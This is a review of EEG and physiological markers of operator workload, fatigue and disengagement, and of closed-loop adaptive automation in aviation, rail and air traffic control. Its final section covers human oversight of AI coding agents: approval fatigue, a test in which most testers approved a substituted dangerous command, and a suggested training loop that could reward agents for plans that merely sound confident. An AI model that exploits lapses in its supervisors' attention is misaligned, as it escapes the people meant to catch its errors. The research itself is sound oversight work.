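Effort withdrawal combines low engagement with high arousal. People tend to stop trying when they judge that they have almost no chance of success. Dehais and colleagues illustrate this with a 7-back task that was too hard for people to manage. Both their performance and their right dorsolateral prefrontal activity dropped. A fast heartbeat could help distinguish someone who has given up under pressure from someone who is daydreaming.

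The other impaired states come from too much engagement. In perseveration, a person sticks to a plan after it has stopped making sense. The signs are again reduced dorsolateral prefrontal activity, along with changes in heart rate and gaze. In inattentional deafness, a person absorbed in one thing fails to notice an audible alarm (inattentional blindness is the visual equivalent). Dehais and colleagues link this deafness to activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, the insula and the upper middle part of the frontal lobe. Activity may also fall in the right temporo-parietal junction, which normally helps redirect attention to unexpected events. Responses in the brain's hearing areas can also be used to check whether the brain registered the alarm.

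The scheme is useful mainly because it separates states that need different kinds of help. Its markers are less convincing. Reduced dorsolateral prefrontal activity appears in mind wandering, effort withdrawal and perseveration, so it could indicate a problem but not which one. Even that indication may be unreliable, because the prefrontal response also shrinks as people become skilled. The insula lies too deep for fNIRS to measure. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is conceptual. They collected the markers from separate lines of research, and an operator in a control room could be in any or none of these states.

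### Why one workload scale is not enough

Frontal theta is the best single EEG marker of workload on average, but it also rises as people tire. In the studies Hemmerich and colleagues reviewed, the most common EEG change with fatigue from long tasks was an increase in both theta and alpha. A monitor that relies on theta could therefore report high workload in an operator who is close to falling asleep. If the system then gave the operator less to do, it might make things worse.

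Adding alpha partly helps to distinguish effort from tiredness. In the earlier example, a busy spell raised theta to 6 and lowered alpha to 5, so the theta/alpha ratio rose from 0.5 to 1.2. If the operator gets tired instead, theta might rise to 6 and alpha to 12, which would leave the ratio at 0.5. This avoids confusing tiredness with effort, but the tiredness goes undetected. At the onset of sleep, alpha fades and slower activity replaces it, so theta could be 6 and alpha 5, the same as in the busy spell.

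Low activation is just as ambiguous. An operator with low theta, a slow heartbeat and few actions may have an easy job, be skilled enough to do a hard job with little effort, or have stopped paying attention. All three cases would score low on a single workload scale, although only the last is a problem.

Several signals together should work better than any one alone. The table lists the patterns we would expect from the reviews above and from how the individual markers behave. Some entries are inferences, and none of the studies in this section tested the full set of markers on the same people.

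| State | EEG | Heart | Eyes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | Theta up, alpha usually down | Faster | Wider pupils, fewer blinks if the task is visual | Frequent, relevant actions |
| Drowsiness | Theta and alpha up, then alpha fades near sleep | Slower | Smaller pupils, long eyelid closures | Slow, uneven responses |
| Ease or skill | Low theta, normal responses to events | Near resting rate | Regular checks of the important displays | Few actions, but prompt ones |
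| Mind wandering | Alpha up, weak responses to events | Near resting rate | Open, but with fewer purposeful checks | Adequate until something unexpected happens |
| Effort withdrawal | Theta falls although demand is high | Faster | Fewer looks at the problem | Actions stop with the problem unsolved |
| Perseveration | No specific sign | Faster | Fixed on one part of the display | Repeats an action that isn't working |
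| Inattentional deafness | Weak response to the alarm | Faster | Fixed on the main task | No reaction to the alarm |

If a supervisor of an automated rail network has theta power well above her normal level during a shift at three in the morning, she could be drowsy or under high workload. A camera can check her eyelids first. If they are closing for a second or more at a time, she is probably drowsy, whatever her theta/alpha ratio. If her eyes are open, her pupils are wide and the control log lists a signal failure that she is dealing with, high workload is far more likely.

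Now suppose a colleague has low theta and high alpha, and has not touched the controls for 20 minutes. If he looks at each important display every few minutes, he may simply be good at the job. But people can look at a display without taking it in. The best way to tell is to see how he responds when something changes, for example when a train is reported late. A weak brain response would suggest his mind is elsewhere, but the response has to be averaged over many events. On a quiet night, collecting enough of them could take hours, while his attention may come and go within minutes. Asking him to acknowledge each change with a key press would give a clearer answer sooner, though it would add a small task.

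Recognising that an operator has withdrawn effort requires knowing what the job demands at that moment. A fast heartbeat with no actions is worrying if the log lists an unresolved failure, but on a quiet network it might only mean that the operator has just come back from a walk.

### From driver to supervisor

Even a well-established marker can be hard to interpret during supervision, as an experiment on a German test track shows. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, had 30 people aged 22 to 64 use a prototype automated car for about 17 minutes in each of three conditions. In one, they drove it themselves. In another, representing Level 2 automation, the car steered and controlled its speed, and the driver had to supervise it constantly. In the third, representing Level 3, the driver could relax unless the car prompted them to take over, which it never did.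 The order varied between drivers.

Throughout each drive, the drivers heard sounds through headphones and knew they could ignore them. Most were one of two beeps, but 90 in each condition were unexpected noises such as laughter or a helicopter. The researchers measured the P3a, a relative of the P300 that is strongest towards the front of the head and follows surprising sounds even when a person has no task involving them. A larger P3a means the sound drew more attention.

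The P3a averaged 1.44 microvolts during manual driving, 1.05 in Level 2 and 0.92 in Level 3. The difference between manual driving and Level 2 was only just significant (p = 0.045), while the difference from Level 3 was clearer (p = 0.011). NASA-TLX scores averaged about 5.4 for manual driving, 5.9 for Level 2 and 3.0 for Level 3. (The paper gives the drop from manual driving to Level 3 as 3.5, but its own figures for the six scales imply 2.4.)

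The P3a was smallest in Level 3, which drivers found the least demanding, so it does not simply measure spare capacity. Figalová and colleagues had expected it to be larger there than in manual driving, in line with earlier simulator studies. They suggest that drivers pay more attention to sounds when they are driving, because a horn or a siren might matter to them, and less when the car is driving itself. Alternatively, the automation may have held the attention of the drivers, none of whom had used an automated car before. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, so a small P3a could mean either that a supervisor is ignoring the surroundings or that they are watching the automation closely.

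Drivers rated the workload in Level 2 almost twice as high as in Level 3, and no lower than when driving themselves, even though the car drove the same way in both levels apart from one deliberate error in Level 2. Watching the car seems to have taken about as much effort as driving it, but the error may also have raised the ratings, since frustration was higher too.

About seven minutes into the Level 2 drive, a safety driver in the passenger seat caused the error by making the car drift slowly to the right. Six of the 30 participants did not detect it, although they had just learned that they had to supervise constantly. Each person experienced only one error, which was harmless, and the safety driver's presence may have made them feel safe. The published results compare the three conditions but do not compare the six drivers who missed the drift with those who caught it. The second comparison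 would test the P3a more directly as a warning sign, but six people are too few for a firm answer.

On-road studies have produced conflicting results on whether supervising a car is easier than driving it. Figalová and colleagues cite one in which heart rate variability indicated lower load in Level 2 than in manual driving, and another in which alpha and theta did not change. In a third, drivers rated Level 2 as more demanding than manual driving, but there were only eight of them, all from the project team. The differences probably depend partly on traffic and on how much drivers trust the car, which workload scores don't measure.

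### Brain responses to a machine's errors

A more specific approach is to look for signs that the supervisor has noticed a mistake. When people make an error, the EEG shows a negative wave over the front and centre of the head, followed by a positive wave further back. A similar pattern appears when they see someone else make an error. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) proposes using these responses to study how people supervise machines. If the response to system errors fades, the supervisor may be disengaging from the task.

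*Human or not human?* compared participants' responses to errors they watched a person and an automated system make in a task with arrowheads. Errors by both produced the negative and positive waves, but the positive wave was smaller when the machine made the error. Responses to both were weaker when the task was hard. Somon and colleagues later connected the smaller response to the machine's errors with complacency. It could also mean that people care more about other people's mistakes, or understand them better.

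In their 2022 experiment, Somon and colleagues used a task closer to real supervision. Eighteen people watched a simulated aircraft that had to turn left or right to avoid obstacles. After the aircraft signaled its choice, the picture froze and the person judged whether the choice was correct. Each person judged 300 choices over two sessions of about 75 minutes, and 40 percent of the choices were wrong.

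Theta power was higher after wrong choices than after correct ones, from about 160 to 450 milliseconds after the announcement. The positive wave was larger for correct choices than for errors from about 530 to 610 milliseconds, which the researchers had not predicted. A monitor that relied on the usual error response might therefore have failed in this task.

The changes over time are the most relevant result for monitoring. By the end of a session, people rated themselves as more bored and much sleepier (6.0 on a nine-point scale, up from 3.7). The theta response to system errors had shrunk, and theta no longer differed clearly between errors and correct choices. Alpha was lower in the first half-second after the announcement, but higher from about 460 to 750 milliseconds after correct choices. People still judged the aircraft's choices as accurately as at the start, and were right 97.6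 percent of the time overall.

This could be an early warning that attention is weakening before performance suffers, or it could be harmless. The researchers suggest that people may have got used to the task and needed less effort to judge each choice. Another possible reason is that they measured theta relative to its level just before each announcement. If an error adds 3 units of theta to a background of 4, the increase is about 2.4 decibels. If tiredness raises the background to 5 and the error still adds 3, the increase is only 2.0 decibels. Tiredness can thus raise theta between events and make the response to them look smaller, which is another reason to state whether a monitor measures background theta or the response to events.

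The experiment also made lapses unlikely. People had to answer after every choice, with no time limit, and the aircraft was wrong so often that nobody could reasonably trust it. A system that made one error in 1,000 choices would, on average, make fewer than one error in a participant's 300 choices, too few to calculate an average response. People would also be much more tempted to become complacent. Error responses are therefore better suited to comparing designs in the laboratory than to monitoring one supervisor of a reliable system.

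The responses appear with algorithms as well as simpler machines. In *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams*, a 2025 conference abstract, people did a task themselves and also watched an algorithm do it. Their brain responses tracked the algorithm's errors whether they were collaborating or competing with it. When competing, they responded faster and made fewer errors of their own. People can evidently follow an algorithm's mistakes closely when they are paying attention, but the result doesn't show how long they would keep it up.

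### Warning signs before a lapse in pilots

Detecting disengagement is becoming urgent in aviation, where airlines and manufacturers are considering having one pilot fly alone during the cruise or for the whole flight. That pilot would mostly supervise automation, with no colleague to notice if their attention faded. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026) reviews sensors worn on the head or aimed at the face that might detect such a lapse.

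In several laboratory experiments, EEG changed shortly before people made a mistake. In one, alpha power over the right parietal cortex rose up to 20 seconds before errors. In another, using Mackworth's clock task, alpha rose about 10 seconds before a missed jump, and the P300 to events in the last 5 seconds before the miss was smaller than usual. This fits the idea that people's attention turns inward before they miss something. It also suggests that disengagement can begin and end within seconds, so a workload score averaged over several minutes could easily hide it.

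A newer method avoids some of the ambiguity of alpha and theta. A light that flickers 14 times a second produces a 14 Hz rhythm in the EEG, and this rhythm is stronger when a person pays attention to what they see. In a 2025 experiment by Ladouce and colleagues that the review describes, people did the clock task for 45 minutes with a flicker so faint they barely noticed it. The rhythm weakened before lapses but, unlike alpha and theta, did not drift over the session. It is not clear whether the method would work in a cockpit, where pilots look at many displays and out of the window.

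Eye signs are easier to record. Tired people tend to blink more, have smaller pupils and move their eyes more slowly. A common measure is the percentage of time the eyes are at least 80 percent closed. It should help detect drowsiness, but it can miss a pilot who is daydreaming with open eyes. The cockpit review is inconsistent about whether fixations, when the eyes rest on one point, get longer or shorter with fatigue. The review also mentions a webcam system that detected signs of fatigue such as yawning with over 96 percent accuracy. That figure covers only detection of the signs, and a pilot's attention can fail well before yawning starts.

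Results from fNIRS are mixed as well. Oxygenated haemoglobin rose over time in several long driving simulations, but was lower in tired people in other studies. In one hour-long memory task, it rose for about 45 minutes and then fell, so a single reading could come from before or after the peak.

According to the review, no pilot-monitoring system of this kind is in operational use. One reason is that sensors have to be comfortable and work despite movement and vibration. Another is that the EEG markers are not specific to fatigue.

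The changes before a lapse are also hard to use as a warning because researchers found them by looking back from known mistakes, while a monitor has to predict mistakes before they happen. A hypothetical two-hour flight with 10 lapses can be divided into 720 periods of 10 seconds. If alpha rises in 8 of the 10 periods just before a lapse, but also in 10 percent of the other 710, the monitor would give 79 warnings, 71 of them false.

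## Automation that adjusts to the operator's measured state

Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the operator's state or the situation. The harm done by a false warning about the operator's state depends on what the warning triggers. It does little harm if it only hides a few irrelevant labels on a screen, but it could do a lot if it moves the operator's work to a computer.

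A system can also step in without a body signal, either when an event occurs, such as a sudden rise in traffic, or when the operator's performance slips. But an event affects some operators more than others, and performance may slip only after the operator is in trouble. Supervisors also do little that a computer could score. Another option, adaptable automation, lets operators switch the help on themselves, but people are often poor judges of their own workload and performance.

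### The closed loop

A system driven by body signals repeats five steps, here with an air traffic controller as the example:

1. **Sense:** electrodes record the controller's EEG.
2. **Estimate:** a model turns the last few seconds of EEG into a workload score.
3. **Decide:** a rule compares the score with a threshold.
4. **Change the task:** the software hides aircraft that will not enter the controller's sector.
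5. **Measure again:** the next score shows whether workload has fallen, and the software keeps or removes the change.

The loop is closed because the system's action affects its next measurement. Negative feedback pushes the operator's state back towards the desired level, as a thermostat does with temperature, while positive feedback pushes the state further away.

A closed loop is harder to evaluate than a model that only classifies recordings, because the system's action can change the signal without changing workload. For example, hiding aircraft on the display leaves less to look at, which may raise alpha power and lower the workload score even if the controller is thinking just as hard.

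### Thresholds, smoothing and hysteresis

The simplest rule turns automated help on when the workload score rises above a threshold and off when it falls below. If the score hovers near the threshold, small random changes make the automation switch on and off repeatedly. The usual remedies are smoothing, which averages recent readings, and hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for switching on and off.

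The invented trace below has a reading every 10 seconds. The single threshold is 0.60. With hysteresis, help turns on above 0.60 and turns off only below 0.50.

| Time (seconds) | Reading | Single threshold | Average of last three | Single threshold on average | Hysteresis on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | Off | – | – | Off |
| 10 | 0.63 | On | – | – | On |
| 20 | 0.58 | Off | 0.59 | Off | On |
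| 30 | 0.64 | On | 0.62 | On | On |
| 40 | 0.55 | Off | 0.59 | Off | On |
| 50 | 0.64 | On | 0.61 | On | On |
| 60 | 0.66 | On | 0.62 | On | On |
| 70 | 0.59 | Off | 0.63 | On | On |
| 80 | 0.52 | Off | 0.59 | Off | On |
| 90 | 0.44 | Off | 0.52 | Off | Off |

The single threshold switches the help on or off six times in 90 seconds. Smoothing reduces this to four times, but the help starts 20 seconds later. Hysteresis switches it only twice without delaying the start, although the help stays on longer at the end.

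Smoothing adds delay. If workload jumps from 0.40 to 0.80, a 30-second average takes 15 seconds to reach 0.60. The help then takes time to reduce workload, and the average takes more time to reflect the reduction. If a traffic peak lasts only a minute, much of the help may come when the controller no longer needs it.

### What a fair comparison requires

Most experiments compare adaptive help with no help. If people do better with adaptive help, it may simply be useful whenever it comes. Experiments can separate the value of the help from the value of its timing by adding two conditions, one that provides the same amount of help at random times and one that leaves it on throughout. The sensors are worth wearing only if people do better with sensor-triggered help than in either of these conditions.

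*Closed-loop cognitive state control* describes a 2024 randomised trial of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease as the clearest proof that adjusting to a signal can bring a benefit of its own. The trial compared stimulation that adjusted with stimulation that did not, so patients received the treatment either way.

### A tracking task that switched between person and computer

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used a closed loop to find out which EEG index best reflected engagement. Their system switched a task between manual and automatic control according to the index being tested. They worked at NASA and wanted a way to judge whether designs for automated flight decks suited human abilities.

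Under negative feedback, the person had to take manual control when the index fell, and the computer took over when it rose. Positive feedback reversed this rule. If an index follows engagement, negative feedback should keep it within a narrow range and cause frequent switches, while positive feedback should cause long spells in one mode. The index that best fitted this pattern was beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta, now known as the engagement index.

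The experiment had only six participants. According to Freeman's *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (1995), Pope and colleagues reported only how the system switched and did not report how well people performed. The experiment therefore showed that the loop behaved as predicted, but not that it helped the people using it. The index may also have responded to the hand movements of manual control rather than to engagement.

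Freeman repeated the experiment with 36 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred in MATB while the computer handled the other sub-tasks. The system calculated one of three engagement indices over the latest 40 seconds, updated it every 2 seconds, and switched between manual and automatic control depending on whether the index was rising or falling. A student whose engagement was low but rising would lose manual control, even though they still needed something to do. Freeman suggested that later systems try using the level of the index instead.

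Tracking error during manual control averaged 11.07 under negative feedback, 8 percent lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. Comparing these conditions is a stricter test than comparing help with no help, because the computer took over some of the time in both. But positive feedback is designed to give people the wrong mode, so the difference may show that badly timed switching worsens performance rather than that well-timed switching improves it. The study had no condition with random switching or with one mode throughout.

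Freeman had performance data for only 18 of the students, six per index. The improvement did not differ significantly between the three indices, although only the engagement index produced more switches under negative feedback. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, but the result gives little reason to think that measuring engagement accurately caused the improvement.

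### Support when controllers are overloaded

In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested adaptive support triggered by EEG signs of overload in a realistic air traffic control simulator in Toulouse. Twelve student controllers near the end of a three-year course each handled two 15-minute scenarios, one with adaptive support and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes, built up over the next five and was heavy for the last five.

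Before the test, each student handled three minutes of light traffic and three of heavy traffic while their EEG was recorded. A program used these calibration recordings to find the combination of frontal theta and parietal alpha that best separated light from heavy traffic, and to set a threshold for each student. It classified the same recordings with 75 percent accuracy on average. This figure may be too high, because the program cut the EEG into two-second windows that overlapped almost completely.

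During the test, the system averaged the score over 30 seconds and switched the support on whenever the average exceeded the threshold. Aricò and colleagues describe no separate threshold for switching it off, so they relied on smoothing to limit flicker. The support changed only the display:

- it showed only critical alerts;
- it highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking on the radio;
- it drew a shrinking box around aircraft at risk of collision;
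- it hid aircraft irrelevant to the sector.

The support came on more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic (p = 0.04). In heavy traffic, the EEG workload score was lower with the support available than without it (p = 0.04). Students were also faster on an index of seven response times (p = 0.045). NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues say in their discussion that the questionnaire confirmed the EEG result.

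The experiment therefore found better performance as well as lower measured workload, but the evidence is weak. The performance index measures how quickly students used the interface, for instance to open a menu and choose a waypoint, not whether they kept aircraft safely apart. With 12 people and several statistical tests, a result with a p-value of 0.045 could also easily be due to chance.

The larger gap is that the students had either adaptive support or none, never permanent support. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling could be just as useful if it were always on, and it would not require electrodes. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent support could reduce workload too far, but they did not test this.

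### Handing work back to controllers

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio et al., 2019) addressed the opposite problem. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute scenario. The automation did almost everything, as designers expect it to in future decades.

In one scenario, automation stayed at this high level. In the other, the system checked every five minutes whether the EEG had mostly indicated low vigilance. If it had, the system handed work back to the controllers, who then had to accept each aircraft by hand, resolve conflicts themselves, cover a larger sector and answer questions about the traffic. The system also used an eye tracker to highlight aircraft they had not looked at for some time. When vigilance recovered, the automation took over again.

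Checking the operator's state every five minutes keeps the automation from switching back and forth rapidly, but it is too slow to catch a lapse that lasts seconds. The system is better suited to detecting a gradual loss of vigilance.

The EEG score indicated low vigilance for 39 percent of the time with adaptive automation and 60 percent with fixed automation. Between the first and last five minutes, the score fell by 21.4 percent with adaptive automation and 49.9 percent with fixed automation. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with adaptive automation (p = 0.045), but this may be partly because accepting an aircraft by hand requires looking at it. Their reports of mind wandering and their NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly.

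The labels used to calibrate the model are a weakness because they rest on an assumption. Di Flumeri and colleagues had each controller monitor traffic for 15 minutes, asking two questions early on to keep them alert, and assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five. The model may therefore have learned to detect any change between those two periods, including signal drift. In the test, it may also have classified the activity of clicking and answering questions as vigilance.

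Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure performance when the automation was in full control, because controllers had nothing to do. Yet they write in their conclusion that controllers performed best with the adaptive system. An automation failure near the end of each scenario would have tested performance, since the purpose of keeping controllers vigilant is to help them take over.

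They also acknowledge that they did not test returning work at random times. They expect that this would slow the decline too, but less effectively. This guess is reasonable, and if the difference turned out to be small, a control room could hand back some work every 15 minutes and do without the EEG.

### Alerts based on predicted performance

Automation could also adjust the sensitivity of an alarm. Alarm systems usually have a low threshold because missing a real hazard is worse than a false alarm, but after many false alarms people respond late or not at all. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, propose using EEG to predict how well an operator is recognising hazards. The alarm would become more sensitive when the operator seems likely to miss them, and could otherwise sound less often.

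One study recorded EEG from 70 construction workers who judged whether 120 photographs of building sites showed a hazard, then sorted the workers into high, medium and low performers by accuracy. A neural network then predicted a worker's group from the EEG with 66 to 70 percent accuracy, depending on the type of hazard. Chance would be 33 percent if the groups were of equal size. The study did not build an alarm that uses these predictions.

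The workers received no alerts, so the study can't show whether such alerts improve performance. The prediction is also uncertain, because Zhou and Liao set aside 20 percent of the data to check the network but do not say whether they kept each worker's recordings together. If they did not, the network may simply have recognised individual workers whose recordings it was trained on. The network also predicted who tends to miss hazards, whereas an adaptive alarm must predict when a particular person is about to miss one.

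Their argument for using performance instead of workload is still worth considering, since low workload alone doesn't show whether an operator needs an alert. They describe a 2009 experiment in which a computer helped people recognise targets when they started to miss changes on a display. Help given this way reduced workload and improved situation awareness compared with both no help and continuous help. Task performance triggered the help, so the experiment supports adaptive automation but not the use of body signals.

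Zhou and Liao also cite a study in which targeting improved more when physiological signals triggered help than when help came at random times or not at all. This suggests that timing can matter, at least in a demanding task that yields plenty of performance data.

### Closed-loop tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have not consistently found a benefit. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), eight licensed pilots worked through a helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. An fNIRS headband estimated whether each pilot's working memory, attention and perception were underloaded, overloaded or in between. A language model then chose whether to guide the pilot by text, sound or a virtual hand pointing at the controls, and how much detail to give. The pilots also did the task in two other conditions, one with randomly chosen types of guidance and one with only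 the checklist and error alerts.

Adaptive guidance kept working memory, one of the system's own measures of workload, in the middle range more often than random guidance or no guidance did. Random guidance did better for perception, and attention did not differ. But pilots made about a third fewer errors with no guidance than with adaptive guidance, and error counts were similar for adaptive and random guidance. Completion times did not differ significantly, although the abstract reports that the system reduced them.

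This experiment is more informative than most because it included a random condition, but it did not test whether fNIRS can be used to choose when to help. In both guided conditions, guidance appeared 10 seconds after the last correct action, and only its type and detail differed.

Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025) trained 15 Dutch military pilots in a virtual cockpit (*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*). After each two-minute trial, a model classified the pilot's workload from the EEG as high or low. The next trial was one level easier if workload was high and one level harder if it was low. The five levels ranged from clear weather to fog with a false horizon. Compared with a fixed sequence from easy to hard, adaptation made no significant difference to workload ratings, engagement or flying performance. After the researchers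 explained the adaptive version, the pilots said they preferred it.

The design gave adaptation little chance to help, since five trials allow only four adjustments. The rule also lacked hysteresis. The only classes were "high" and "low", so the system had no way to register that the difficulty was right. If a pilot found level 3 slightly too hard and level 2 slightly too easy, the system would alternate between them indefinitely, even with a perfect model. A class between "high" and "low" that left the difficulty unchanged would prevent this.

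*Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* (Juárez, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports the most positive recent result. In 25 simulated pilot–engineer teams, the engineer saw a traffic light, based partly on the pilot's EEG, that indicated whether to speak on the radio, wait or stay silent. The pilot also received vibration cues. Communication errors were more than 30 percent lower with the system, and pilots reacted faster to urgent warnings. However, the comparison was again with no adaptation, and a light that turned red at random, or whenever the task was known to be hard, might have prevented some of the same errors.

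In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people remotely controlled a robot's two arms with no assistance, constant assistance or assistance that adapted to their detected emotional state. On the first task, adaptive assistance caused less negative feeling than constant assistance, but people without any assistance felt best and reported the lowest workload. Assistance can thus add work, because the person has to understand and adjust to what the machine is doing.

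Whether an adaptive system appears to reduce workload may also depend on how workload is measured. Attygalle, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Adaptive Interfaces through EEG-derived and Self-reported Mental Workload Indicators*, compared an adaptive data display with a fixed one in 20 people. Participants gave lower NASA-TLX workload ratings with the adaptive display, but their EEG theta power tended to rise.

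### Choosing a response

A system that identifies the operator's state correctly must also respond to it suitably. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System*, distinguish between simplifying part of a task and moving a whole task to the automation. A third option is to control when information arrives. *The Communications Scheduler* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that schedules incoming messages to help people understand them and keep track of the situation.

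| Response | When it should help | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a task | Overload, if the automation can do the task reliably | The operator loses track of the task and may have to take it back suddenly |
| Handing a task back | Boredom or mind wandering when demand is low | Demand rises just after the operator receives extra work |
| Simplifying the display | Visual overload or fixation on one area | The software hides something the operator needs |
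| Holding messages | Short peaks in workload | An urgent message waits too long |
| Alerting | A missed event or a brief lapse | False alarms interrupt the operator and teach them to ignore alerts |
| Prompting a break | Fatigue or drowsiness | Nobody is available to take over |

Simplifying the display is the easiest change to reverse, so it is a sensible choice when the workload estimate is unreliable. Having the automation take over a task is riskier, because an operator who takes the task back must first catch up on what the automation did. Breaks suit fatigue best, but none of the experiments above tested them. They also depend on staffing, because a controller working alone has nobody to take over when the software suggests a break.

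Automation that relieves overload can worsen disengagement. Suppose a monitoring system misclassifies a drowsy rail supervisor's raised theta as high workload, so the automation takes over some of her tasks. With less to do, she becomes drowsier and her theta rises further, which keeps the automation on. The misclassification turns the intended negative feedback into positive feedback. Hysteresis would prolong the error, because the workload score would have to fall well below the threshold that triggered the automation before she got her tasks back.

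The two air traffic control systems show how easily this could happen. They came from overlapping research teams, and both used the same type of algorithm, with theta and alpha among the inputs. One simplified the display when workload was high, and the other gave controllers more to do when vigilance was low. Because frontal theta tends to rise in both states, a wrong estimate could give an exhausted controller less to do, or a busy one extra work during an emergency.

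Wen and colleagues built a system that gave overloaded pilots brief, mainly visual cues and gave underloaded pilots more detail through several senses at once. This is the right principle, but it makes an error in measuring workload more harmful, because a system that mistakes overload for underload will add text and speech when the pilot can least absorb them.

Checking the task as well as the operator would prevent some of these errors. The control software has data on how many alarms are active and whether a failure is in progress. A designer could let the automation take over tasks only when demand is high, and hand them back only when demand is low and nothing urgent is happening. If the signals and the task log conflict, the system could prompt the operator to confirm a routine change before moving any work.

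## Monitoring people who supervise AI systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out in several steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Supervising one differs from watching a radar screen, and researchers have only begun to measure it. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents are already common.

### What the work consists of

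Part of a supervisor's job is to approve an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Supervisors also review what the agent produces, such as a code change or a report. Because an agent can work alone for a long time, some people run several at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when needed.

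*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for following several coding agents. The 16 participants finished more tasks with it, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. But some felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking, and they didn't always know how to steer an agent that needed help. Bainbridge described the same trade-off in industrial plants.

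An air traffic controller knows in advance what two aircraft on a collision course look like. Someone reviewing a language model's answers has no such cue, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. The reviewer has to read the answer, think of what could have gone wrong, and often run a test. A coding agent also writes faster than anyone can read. An overloaded controller has to act at once, but finished code can usually wait, so an overloaded reviewer may build up a backlog or start to skim.

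In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers described moving from writing code to supervising it. One engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI had made the work harder because engineers accountable for the result had to check it line by line. But approving routine commands is repetitive and takes little thought, so the same person could face both overload and underload within an hour.

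### Approval fatigue

People who approve one harmless request after another may stop paying attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is part of a wider problem, and they extend Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade to people who supervise agents. If developers train the agent on users' approvals, hasty approvals could reward plans that are easy to skim and explanations that merely sound confident.

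This is a position paper, and some steps in its argument have more support than others. The training loop is a possibility that nobody has demonstrated. Much of the evidence on fading skills comes from people who used AI for their own tasks, not from people who supervised agents. Skills also fade more slowly than attention, which can fade within a session. A physiological signal might detect fading attention, but an EEG headset will not detect that a reviewer has lost technical knowledge, such as how databases work.

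The largest test of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, the vendor of Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly every command were safe.

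In a more informative experiment, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for this automated check. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people at work may be more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may include more people who click quickly. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation. About 83 percent of testers missed the command even when it came early, so a monitor triggered by signs of tiredness would have come too late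 for most of them.

Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default for many users, which removes most of the approval requests. Users had already been moving toward giving the system more autonomy. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and they allow it more autonomy as they gain experience. For routine commands, the automated check may well be better than monitoring the person who clicks "approve". It leaves people with the harder work of judging plans and finished work.

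### The "AI brain fry" survey

The phrase "AI brain fry" comes from a survey by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, published in the *Harvard Business Review*. The survey covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of AI users said they had felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. ITPro reports rates of 26 percent in marketing, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent in management.

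The survey also compared people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight with people whose AI work needed little. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the high-oversight group had 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. The 14 percent difference in effort is separate from the 14 percent who reported brain fry.

The question about brain fry covered any past experience of this kind of fatigue, so a single episode counts the same as a daily problem. Respondents also had to decide for themselves that AI was the cause. People who oversee AI closely may have harder jobs to begin with, which weakens the comparison of high and low oversight. Workers using four or more AI tools reported lower productivity, but people can use that many tools without supervising any agents.

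Self-reports like these can show that supervising AI feels tiring and help researchers choose which occupations to study first, but they can't establish whether reviewers missed more errors or when in the day their attention failed. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes, but the survey did not count those mistakes.

### Workload in people who use AI

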